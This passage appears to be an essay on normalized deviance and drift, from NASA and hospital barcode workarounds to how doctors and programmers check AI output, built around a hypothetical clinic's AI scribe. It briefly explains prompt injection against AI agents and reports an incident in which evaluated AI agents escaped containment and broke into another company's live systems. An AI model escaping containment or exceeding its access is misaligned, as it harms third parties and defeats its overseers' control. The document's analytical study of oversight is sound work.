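Popular accounts usually simplify normalized deviance to corner-cutting that becomes routine, as in the title of the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*. Columbia Magazine defines it as departures from safety protocols becoming ingrained, although earlier in the same article it reports Vaughan's finding that NASA consistently followed its decision-making structure.

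Vaughan herself began with the popular view. As she recounts in *Theorizing disaster*, she picked Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct because the presidential commission had listed so many broken rules. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the most controversial ones against NASA's procedures and found that the staff had complied. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, which it took to mean that he had ignored it. But a NASA waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review. Also, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the pre-launch teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, so it heard little from those who had thought it was safe.

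Vaughan concluded that "conformity, not deviance" had caused the disaster. The later board accused NASA of cutting corners by launching before engineers had finished their work on known flaws, but NASA's procedures permitted that. Over the years, people came to interpret the damage as a sign that the machine was working normally rather than a sign of danger.

Breaking rules is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for normalization of deviance. Suppose our doctor signs a stack of drafts unread on one terrible evening and tells the manager the next morning that this was dangerous. The doctor has broken a rule but still recognizes the danger. Now suppose the doctor reads every draft in full and keeps finding invented details. At first each one alarms the staff, but after six months they regard such errors as a quirk of the scribe, and the manager extends the tool to two more sites because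 the doctors always catch the mistakes. Nobody has broken a rule, yet this case resembles the O-ring case much more closely than the first one does.

Columbia fits the rule-following account less well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that an informal chain of command had developed outside NASA's rules, and that mission managers held engineers to strict protocol but didn't meet on a regular schedule themselves. The theory also faces a moral objection. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." If budgets, professional training and hierarchy explain an accident, it can be hard to say what any one person did wrong. The board gave much the same explanation but insisted that individuals remained accountable.

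### Drift and normalization

Safety researchers have several theories of drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice toward the limit of safe operation, and many writers use them interchangeably with Vaughan's.

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as bounded by three limits: financial failure, unbearable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers push away from the financial limit and workers push away from the workload limit, so practice migrates toward the safety limit, which is also the hardest to see.

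Scott Snook developed the idea of "practical drift" in a book about a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Units that worked separately had each let local habits replace the written procedures. These habits suited each unit's own tasks and caused no trouble until the units had to coordinate closely. Each unit then assumed that the others were still following the written procedures.

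*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Sidney Dekker's broader theory of "drift into failure" as movement toward the edge of safe operation under sustained competitive pressure, in which each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify.

None of these theories requires Vaughan's central step, in which people notice a sign of danger, examine it and decide that it isn't one. Someone under Rasmussen's pressures may know that they are working close to the limit of safety. The distinction affects what our clinic should do. If a thirty-patient day leaves no time to read, Rasmussen's account fits, and the clinic should look at the workload. If the doctor signs quickly because a pharmacist will catch a wrong dose, while the pharmacist relies on the doctor's signature, Snook's account fits, and the two of them need to talk. But if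 the staff have seen many errors by the scribe and now consider them harmless, extra time will not help much, because they no longer think there is anything to look for.

### From launch reviews to hospital shortcuts

The concept had spread well beyond NASA by the time anyone applied it to AI. Vaughan noticed that reporters began using her terms early in the Columbia investigation, whether or not they quoted her. In March 2005, the US patient-safety website PSNet recommended her book to people in healthcare. The summary in PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) mentions "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which is close to an explanation Vaughan had rejected, that individuals concealed what they knew.

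The ethicist John Banja applied the idea to frontline healthcare workers in a 2010 article. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) uses Banja's list of contributing factors to explain why office workers ignore security rules. The factors include a belief that the rules are stupid and inefficient, uneven knowledge, new technology that disrupts working habits, a feeling that the rules don't apply to oneself, and a belief that one is breaking the rule for the good of the patient. Most of these are reasons for knowingly breaking a rule, whereas NASA's engineers were proud of following theirs. Defenders of Safety-II also give the last reason for many adaptations, so a nurse's decision to skip a step for a patient's sake could be called normalized deviance in one literature and adaptive resilience in the other.

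Vaughan's own writing gives some support for this wider use. In *System Effects*, she allows that people may at first see an act as deviant but lose their sense of the risk when it turns out well, and that newcomers who object may give in when told that this is how things are done here. She applies the pattern to drug use in professional sport and to Enron. A nurse's shortcut could easily develop in the same way.

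Normalized deviance is harder to establish on a hospital ward than it was at NASA, though. Vaughan used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to trace what engineers thought about the seals from one flight to the next. A shortcut on a ward leaves almost no such record. People who call it normalized deviance have usually seen that behavior changed and are guessing that the perception of danger changed too. The staff may instead have been tired, or may never have thought the skipped step was useful.

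In 2023 Nejc Sedlar and colleagues published a systematic review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. Barkett and colleagues report that the review found the same dynamics in every sector, and infer that these are built into any organization that manages risk under competitive pressure. That inference goes too far, because Sedlar and colleagues were reviewing how researchers had applied the concept of normalized deviance, so the studies they collected were likely to find it. The review is good evidence that researchers in many industries find the concept useful, but it can't be used to estimate how many workplaces normalize deviance.

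### The argument applied to AI tools

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the concept to AI in a 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes its central passage. Rehberger is concerned with AI agents that take consequential actions based on output nobody can fully trust. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. Rehberger argues that because nothing bad happens most of the time, companies gradually relax their guard or stop having a human check at all, since "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Unlike NASA, they also face attackers, who can wait until the checks have lapsed.

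Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind past disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They find all four in the companies that develop AI, which write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and whose safety teams may lack the authority to change a decision. They argue that because normalization can occur through rule-following, a company could complete all its safety processes and still be heading for disaster.

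Neither work studied operators. Rehberger writes mainly about vendors and the organizations that deploy agents, and a nurse or caseworker has no launch schedule to protect and no regulator to influence. Adapted to operators, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. Operators skip a safeguard on an AI tool's output, or do it less thoroughly.
2. Nothing visible goes wrong.
3. Skipping the safeguard becomes the normal way to work.
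4. The people responsible for oversight don't see how much protection has gone.
5. When the tool eventually makes a serious error, there is no margin left to absorb it.

### Who decides that a skipped check is deviant

The first premise is often true as a description, as Wu and colleagues' survey of developers showed, but the word "deviance" is open to dispute.

The people doing the work at NASA never saw it as deviant, though Vaughan says it appeared so to outsiders after the accidents. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows they might die. If a habit counts as deviant only once it has ended in harm, anyone who uses the word beforehand is assuming the conclusion.

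This is harder with AI tools because there may be no standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues observe that a new technology has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. For example, a software team can't deviate from a policy on approving an agent's commands if it never had one.

Our clinic partly escapes the objection, because its rule that doctors must read every draft was in place before anyone knew how things would turn out. The worried manager can therefore point out, without waiting for an accident, that the doctor is breaking the rule. But a broken rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for what Vaughan described. NASA had a more useful baseline in its design, which predicted no erosion at all, so anyone could have measured how far the agency had moved from it. The clinic could create an equivalent by writing down, before it starts using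 a scribe, which errors it will accept and how often.

### Quiet months

The second premise, that nothing visible goes wrong, fits AI tools better than the shuttle. NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, took the joints apart and measured the damage. Nobody inspects a signed note that way. If the scribe invented a symptom and the doctor missed it, the clinic probably won't find out, so it has less evidence than NASA did.

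The obvious reply is that nothing may have gone wrong. Months of uneventful use are some evidence that a workaround is safe, but how strong that evidence is depends on how rare the feared error is and whether anybody would have noticed it.

Some failures are visible. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being evaluated escaped containment and broke into another company's live systems. A company that uses agents could take this as a strong warning. It could also decide that a test's circumstances are unlikely to recur in its own offices, which is roughly how NASA's engineers reasoned about the cold launch of January 1985.

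### Complacency or learning

The most relevant historical case for the third premise, that skipping becomes the norm, is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there had for years improvised workarounds for minor anomalies, since they could hardly treat each one as a crisis. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor. Barkett and colleagues argue that by then practice had moved so far from procedure that the operators lacked the means to recognize what was happening. They acknowledge that most writers instead attribute the accident to the complexity of a plant in which one failure quickly led to another. If those writers are right, following procedure strictly might not have saved the reactor, and the workarounds may have been a symptom of the complexity.

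Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence on AI companies, such as revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers, is as consistent with normalization as with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions, which weakens the premise considerably. They suggest that looking at what prompts each revision can partly distinguish the two.

Operators' behavior can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose our doctor reads twelve drafts in full each evening in January but only five in June. The doctor may have become complacent after months without a complaint, or may have learned which visits the scribe handles well. Either would lead the doctor to check less, and either would feel like experience. Neither the worried manager nor the approving one can tell from the decline alone whether it reflects normalization or expertise.

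### What the overseers see

The fourth premise has a close parallel at the clinic. Suppose the manager receives a monthly figure showing that doctors signed 100% of notes before filing them, and passes it to the clinic's owners, who include it in a report to the health authority. As with the Flight Readiness Review, each layer of approval makes people more confident that doctors are checking the scribe's work, even though it adds no information and the figure measures only signatures.

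Still, overseers can miss a workaround for reasons other than structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but officials drew the wrong conclusion from it. The clinic's manager may not know that the doctor skims, because the doctor hasn't mentioned it and nobody has asked. That problem is easier to fix, and a frank conversation might be enough, provided the doctor has no reason to fear it.

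The premise is also too pessimistic if it means that oversight always fails. When signals were strong, as with faulty wiring, NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months. Vaughan notes that some engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier gotten another launch delayed by two months. Oversight failed on problems that were ambiguous and seemed tolerable. A scribe that replaces a drug's name with "plant care" would probably get a manager's attention, but one that occasionally adds a plausible symptom might not.

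### Cases that ended in disaster

The last premise is that when the serious error comes, nothing remains to stop it. NASA engineers wrongly relied on the second O-ring to hold if the first one failed. Our doctor might similarly rely on a pharmacist, a specialist or the patient to notice a mistake in the notes. Some of them will, but a specialist who reads the false detail in an official record has little reason to doubt it.

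The argument is weakest on how often skipped checks end this way, because its proponents chose cases that ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say that they selected Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes for the quality of their records, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Presidential commissions do not investigate workarounds that cause no harm, such as a step that a hospital's nurses have skipped for twenty years without harming anyone. Departures from procedure are far more common than accidents, as in the military flights that Cord and Powell analysed.

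Vaughan has taken this problem seriously. She told Stoltz (2018) in an interview that she chose air traffic control for her next book as a "negative case", an organization where people mostly get things right. In *System Effects*, she writes that researchers know less about organizations that began to decline and then recovered. Without more such cases, nobody can say what share of skipped safeguards leads to serious harm. The worried manager has good reason to investigate the doctor's habit, but not to predict that it will lead to disaster.

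Even if the manager is right, the clinic may never have a disaster. When a shuttle breaks up on camera, the government appoints a commission, but a false line in a medical note harms one patient, perhaps a year later and in a different hospital, where nobody connects the harm with the scribe. To find out whether its safety margin is gone, the clinic will have to check old notes itself.

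## What outcomes show about a workaround's safety

Both managers at our clinic argue from outcomes, and both could be right without the clinic knowing whether the doctor's habit of comparing routine drafts with jotted words is safe. The manager who approves of the habit points out that the doctor has been doing this for months and no patient has come to harm. The manager who worries about it replies that sooner or later a patient will.

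### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each skimmed note has the same chance, p, of harming a patient. The chance that n skimmed notes in a row harm nobody is then (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the highest p not ruled out is the one where (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n.

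Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They meant it for surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, or who read that someone else's complication rate is zero. They credit the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley and apply it to samples larger than 30.

After 300 skimmed notes without harm, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%, so the doctor's record is compatible with any rate of harm from zero to one note in 100. If a habit harms one patient in 500, there is about a 55% chance that 300 notes will pass without harm (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). A manager who approved any habit after 300 uses without harm would therefore approve this one more often than not.

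This calculation assumes that the clinic hears about every harm. If it hears about only one in ten, the clean record limits the rate of *known* harms to 1%, and the true rate could be as high as 10%. At that rate, about 30 of the 300 notes would have harmed someone. The clinic would have heard about three of those cases on average, but there would still be a 5% chance that it heard about none. One in ten is only an illustration, and the clinic doesn't know what share of harms it hears about.

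The table shows how slowly the limit falls for a doctor who skims twenty notes an evening.

| Skimmed notes with no known harm | Evenings needed | Upper limit if every harm comes to light | Upper limit if one harm in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Some statisticians think the rule discards too much information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people usually know something about an event before they start counting, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" about it. Suppose another clinic had followed up 1,000 skimmed notes from the same scribe and found that five had led to harm. Our clinic could add its own 300 clean notes to those and estimate the rate at five in 1,300, or about 0.4%. This is a best estimate, whereas the 1% is a ceiling, and it is probably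 more useful to a manager. It is also above zero, whereas people tend to take "it works" to mean that the rate is zero.

Another objection, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, is that adding several limits together compounds the pessimism in each. If the clinic had three AI tools, each with 300 clean uses, it might add the three 1% limits and conclude that a patient exposed to all three could face a risk of 3%. But if the combined risk were 3%, all three records would almost never be clean. The 95% limit on the combined risk is still about 1%.

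Neither objection resolves the more basic problem that a clean record describes only one way of working. The managers disagree about whether skimming is worse than reading in full, and reading in full also leads to some harm. Suppose one fully read note in 2,000 harms somebody and skimming doubles that to one in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic would need about 47,000 fully read notes and as many skimmed ones, far more than any single doctor's experience provides.

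### What an accident would show

The worried manager's prediction that it will end badly has a similar weakness, because it is true of almost any practice that goes on for long enough, including the prescribed one. At twenty skimmed notes an evening and 220 working days a year, the doctor will skim 44,000 notes in ten years. Even if only one in 10,000 does any harm, the chance of at least one harmed patient is about 99%. The chance would be the same for fully read notes with the same harm rate.

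If harm did occur, it would also show less than people usually suppose. One harmed patient in 300 notes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 12,000 to one in 54. The accident would show that skimming can let a harmful error through, and an investigator might learn exactly how. It wouldn't show whether the doctor had been careful or reckless, and neither did the 300 clean notes.

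An accident is stronger evidence when its mechanism is clear, for example if an invented symptom got past the comparison because the doctor had jotted down nothing about it. But the clinic could have found that weakness by thinking about how the check works, before anyone got hurt.

### When the count starts again

The rule of three requires that the uses be independent of one another and that the probability stay constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook. Both conditions are hard to meet when the uses involve AI tools.

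Errors often come in batches. If a scribe mistranscribes the name of one common drug, every note that mentions the drug is at risk, and a hundred notes about the same few conditions provide less evidence than a hundred varied ones. The doctor's 300 notes may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, in which case the upper limit is 3%.

The probability changes whenever the tool does. If the vendor replaces the AI model behind the scribe, the 300 clean notes came from a product the clinic no longer uses, and the count for the new version starts at zero. If the vendor updated the model every month, the doctor would skim about 400 notes per version, so the limit would never fall below 0.75%, even after ten years of uneventful use.

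Restarting from zero may be too strict after a small update. The argument for using prior information is most helpful here, because the old record can still inform a starting estimate if there is good reason to think the new version behaves like the old one. But a customer often can't tell whether an update is small. A change that improves most notes may introduce a new kind of mistake in a few.

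New kinds of cases have the same effect even when the software doesn't change. If 290 of the doctor's clean notes came from adults and 10 from children, the record for children is only ten notes. For a sample that small, the exact calculation is better than the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit of about 26% on the error rate. The overall record of 300 doesn't show this. It is also a poor guide to how the scribe will perform in the first consultation through an interpreter or with the first patient who has a rare disease.

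A third change is in the operator, which makes it easy to overlook. If the doctor checks a little less each month because nothing has gone wrong, most of the clean record comes from months of more careful checking, so it is weak evidence that the way the doctor works now is safe.

### How people read a run of successes

Organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described this process in a 1988 article about the Challenger accident. They set out three views of how past success affects the chance of future success. In the first, it has no effect, as with coin tosses. In the second, success shows competence and so makes further success more likely. In the third, success makes failure more likely, because people grow confident and trim whatever looks like waste until something breaks. Starbuck and Milliken called this trimming "fine-tuning" and argued that managers tend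 to credit their own organization for success that was partly luck.

Their evidence was a case study, so it can't show how common the pattern is. But they had reason to worry about confidence, because the 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger ruled out only a loss rate above about 12%.

Experiments have tested part of the idea. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, events in which only chance prevented a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they proposed that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk hasn't changed.

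In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that the flaw caused a problem but a lucky alignment of the sun made it harmless, and some that the craft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although the manager had made the same decisions in every version. Anyone who judges our doctor's habit by whether a patient complained is similarly judging a decision by its outcome.

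In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. To separate the effect of near misses from that of the underlying risk, they showed two groups the same failure data but gave only one group a further paragraph about near misses, according to the paper's electronic companion. Reading that paragraph made participants more willing to drive on.

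Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin's *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) extended the researchers' spacecraft work to hurricanes, examining whether people who had escaped an earlier one by good luck would protect themselves against the next. These people bought less insurance than other participants, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. They were also less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters showed the same effect as the general public, so training in risk doesn't seem to remove it.

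How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but became more cautious after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. In their summary on PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and note that almost any near miss can be read either way.

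Our doctor has near misses too. One evening, while comparing the scribe's note with the jotted words, the doctor finds an invented allergy and deletes it. The doctor could conclude that the comparison works, or that only one quick check kept a false allergy out of the record. Both conclusions are correct, but the experiments suggest that the first would lead to less checking next month.

The original researchers have replicated the finding at least once. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) again found that participants who read about a harmless near miss took fewer protective measures against a hurricane than those who read nothing about past storms. Participants who read about a near miss with visible bad consequences did not reduce their precautions in this way. The harmless near miss did not change people's general appetite for risk, but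 it made them more optimistic, and that optimism explained the weaker precautions. A replication by the same team is less convincing than one by independent researchers, and choices about an imaginary hurricane had no real consequences for the participants.

These results are also only limited evidence that operators reason badly. Participants in the rover experiment had figures for the risk, so a lucky escape gave them little reason to revise it. Our doctor doesn't know the scribe's harm rate, so a month without incident is real evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. The more likely mistake is to treat fifteen evenings without incident as ruling out a rate of one in 500.

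### Counting mistakes on hospital wards

A researcher can watch operators at work and record both their workarounds and their mistakes, rather than infer safety from an absence of complaints. Some of the best studies of this kind concern barcode scanning in hospitals. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and a computer warns of any mismatch with the prescription. Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the system can prevent an error only if the nurse scans before giving the drug and deals with one patient at a time. If the nurse scans afterwards, the record still looks perfect, but the scan came too late to protect the patient.

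*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined how nurses used these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer records covering more than 300,000 administrations at four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, supply-room walls or their own belts, so that they could scan them without going to the bedside. Others scanned one package several times instead of each package in the dose, or muted alarms that might wake someone.

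The researchers also listed 31 causes, many of them outside the nurses' control. Some carts were too big for patients' rooms, and some labels were unreadable because a reminder to scan the barcode covered them. Another cause was misplaced trust in the scanner. Nurses sometimes stopped checking the drug's name and dose against the record by eye because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake.

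Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. These figures don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, because an override may be the proper response to a torn label, and a workaround such as scanning a spare barcode needs no override. Koppel and colleagues listed errors that each workaround could make possible, but they didn't count actual errors or injuries. They also allowed that some workarounds might be neutral or even good for patients. They had more direct evidence that scanning is worth doing, since about 24,000 alerts at the four hospitals over one year apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

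A Dutch team, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, counted errors as well as workarounds in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). Trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their rounds in four hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. The students watched 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients and saw workarounds in about two-thirds of the administrations (66% in the 2018 paper, 62.7% in a later analysis of the same data). The most common workaround was not scanning at all.

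Administrations with a workaround were more likely to include an error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds are the chance that an error happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not quite a tripling of the risk. If 5% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply about 14% among those with a workaround.

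The association is strong and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, because a hard shift can cause both. In van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues' *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one. An overstretched nurse may skip a scan and also forget a tablet, which scanning everything else would not have prevented. The researchers adjusted their results statistically, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The factors they examined for workarounds included staffing and time of day, but not interruptions or how ill the patient was.

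The types of error are another reason for caution. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, drugs that nobody had ordered 8%, and wrong doses 6%. Scanning guards most directly against wrong drugs and wrong doses. If the pharmacy fails to send a drug, the nurse can neither scan it nor give it, so some of the association may exist because the same shortage could cause both an unscanned medication and an omission. The study would be better evidence that workarounds cause errors if the extra errors were mostly ones that a scan would have caught.

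Errors also don't always cause harm. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, cites British research in which 0.6% to 21% of administration errors that reached patients harmed them. That range is too wide to convert the odds ratio into a number of injured patients.

One detail of the Dutch study supports the approving manager. The students had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to in the 3,633 administrations with workarounds that they watched. The rule of three puts the upper limit on such errors at about one in 1,200, assuming that the students would have recognized every one and that the administrations were independent. They weren't fully independent, since only 272 nurses gave all the drugs. The limit is also not reassuring at the scale of a hospital, since it would allow about 160 potentially dangerous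 errors a month at Koppel and colleagues' four hospitals if workarounds were as common there as in the Dutch study.

The barcode studies support the worried manager more than the approving one, because people who skipped the safeguard made more mistakes, whatever the reason. The studies also suggest that ordering people to stop might achieve little where the cause is a broken scanner or a shortage of nurses. More than a decade after Koppel and colleagues' study, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues still found departures from the scanning policy in more than half of their observations of nurses at a Norwegian hospital (*Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, 2021), according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021).

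### Measuring outcomes with AI tools

We shouldn't apply the Dutch odds ratio to our clinic, because the scanner checks a nurse's work, whereas our doctors check a machine's. The scanner works by matching codes, while a doctor's check depends on attention and memory. Skimming a draft only weakens the doctor's check, but the tool being checked is unreliable, so skimming could easily be more dangerous than skipping a scan, which removes a reliable check on the nurse. It could also be less dangerous if tired doctors catch little even when they read every line.

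A comparable study of AI scribes would have to record how the doctor reviewed each draft, establish what was said in the room, and follow the patient afterwards. The earlier research on operators covers only parts of this, and none of those studies measured whether people came to more harm where operators worked around the tool. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers can't show whether a careless approval led to a damaged system, Atiku and colleagues had no patients to follow up, and physicians' editing records can't show whether the unchanged notes were right.

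The clinic could learn a good deal without waiting for such a study by counting errors, which are far more common than injuries. It learned almost nothing from the lack of reported harm in 300 skimmed notes. Suppose it kept the recordings for those notes, and a colleague compared each signed note with what was said and found significant errors in 12 of them. The clinic could then estimate the error rate at roughly 2% to 7%.

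Comparing those notes with the ones the doctor read in full would repeat the problem of the Dutch study, because the doctor reads notes from complicated visits in full and skims the easy ones. To avoid this, the clinic could choose at random which routine drafts the doctor reads line by line, and have the colleague correct any errors in either group before another clinician sees them. If skimming left errors in 4% of notes and full reading in 2%, about 1,100 notes per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five doctors could produce enough notes for both groups in about five weeks.

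## How well informal checks of AI output work

If our clinic counted the errors left in its signed notes, it would learn how often its doctors' checks fail, but not why. To find out why, an observer who knows where the mistakes are has to watch people check AI output. Researchers have done this with programmers, whose work is easier to mark than a doctor's because anyone can run the code.

### Silent defects in a laboratory

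In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers had planned. Each participant worked on six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, it made a mistake that caused automatic checks to fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it introduced a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

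Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defects in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result (39%). They rarely suspected that they had missed anything. For 43 of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their results after the first three tasks hardly lowered their confidence in the next three.

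Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they caught it. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than people who gave themselves lower ratings. So if our doctor admits to rushing on Tuesday, the manager should probably take that seriously, but asking two doctors which of them is more careful won't help much.

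Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that operators learn to spot AI mistakes by using AI a lot, but nobody in the study had used this agent before, and operators may learn to spot mistakes by getting used to one tool rather than by using AI in general.

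### Plenty of checking, poorly aimed

Participants did some checking of their own, beyond the compulsory checks, in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a lack of checking does not fully explain the missed defects. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to these informal checks.

In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, for instance by rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They failed to see what the evidence meant in five of the 35 and recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it in four. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code.

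One of the tasks shows why it matters what a check is aimed at. The agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the task also covered. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

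Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (about 91% did so in both), but they were better at recognizing a defect when they had evidence of it. One participant said that failing a task in the first round had suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". The improvement is encouraging for operator training because it came after participants saw which of their own checks had failed, though practice may also explain some of it.

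Our doctor's two habits differ in the same way, since reading a draft to see whether it makes sense is a generic check and comparing it with the jotted words is a specific one.

### What a visible failure does to attention

The researchers also looked at whether an obvious mistake makes people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9%).

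If this result is reliable, one good output is enough to end the extra caution that a bad one prompts. A doctor who has just noticed a mistaken note about "plant care" would read the next draft closely and, if it was good, read later drafts less closely.

But the 11 tasks came from just six people. Even if each task had come from a different person, a result of 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 41%. The 9% is also oddly low. When participants met the silent defect before that round's visible failure, they fixed it about 39% of the time. If a failure made people alert for a while and the effect then wore off, detection should have fallen back to roughly 39%, not far below it. Either a success straight after a failure makes people unusually complacent, or those six people were unrepresentative. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

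The laboratory setting also limits the other results. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. The agent was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than most people would tolerate at work, and people may look less hard for rarer errors. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on a serious one. The finding that people can check, feel confident and still miss the error probably carries over outside the laboratory, but we shouldn't conclude that our doctor misses 61% of the scribe's errors.

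A similar pattern appeared with an agent that uses a web browser. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Participants noticed this in only three of the six cases. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

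The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A tool that makes checking quicker and more pleasant can therefore leave operators feeling safer while they make about as many errors.

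### Reading some drafts and skipping others

Operators at work also decide which outputs to check at all, unlike programmers in a laboratory, who had to hand in every task. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about their use of AI in clinical documents. Of these, 56 used it at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries. Only about one in five staff members knew of any hospital guidance on using AI.

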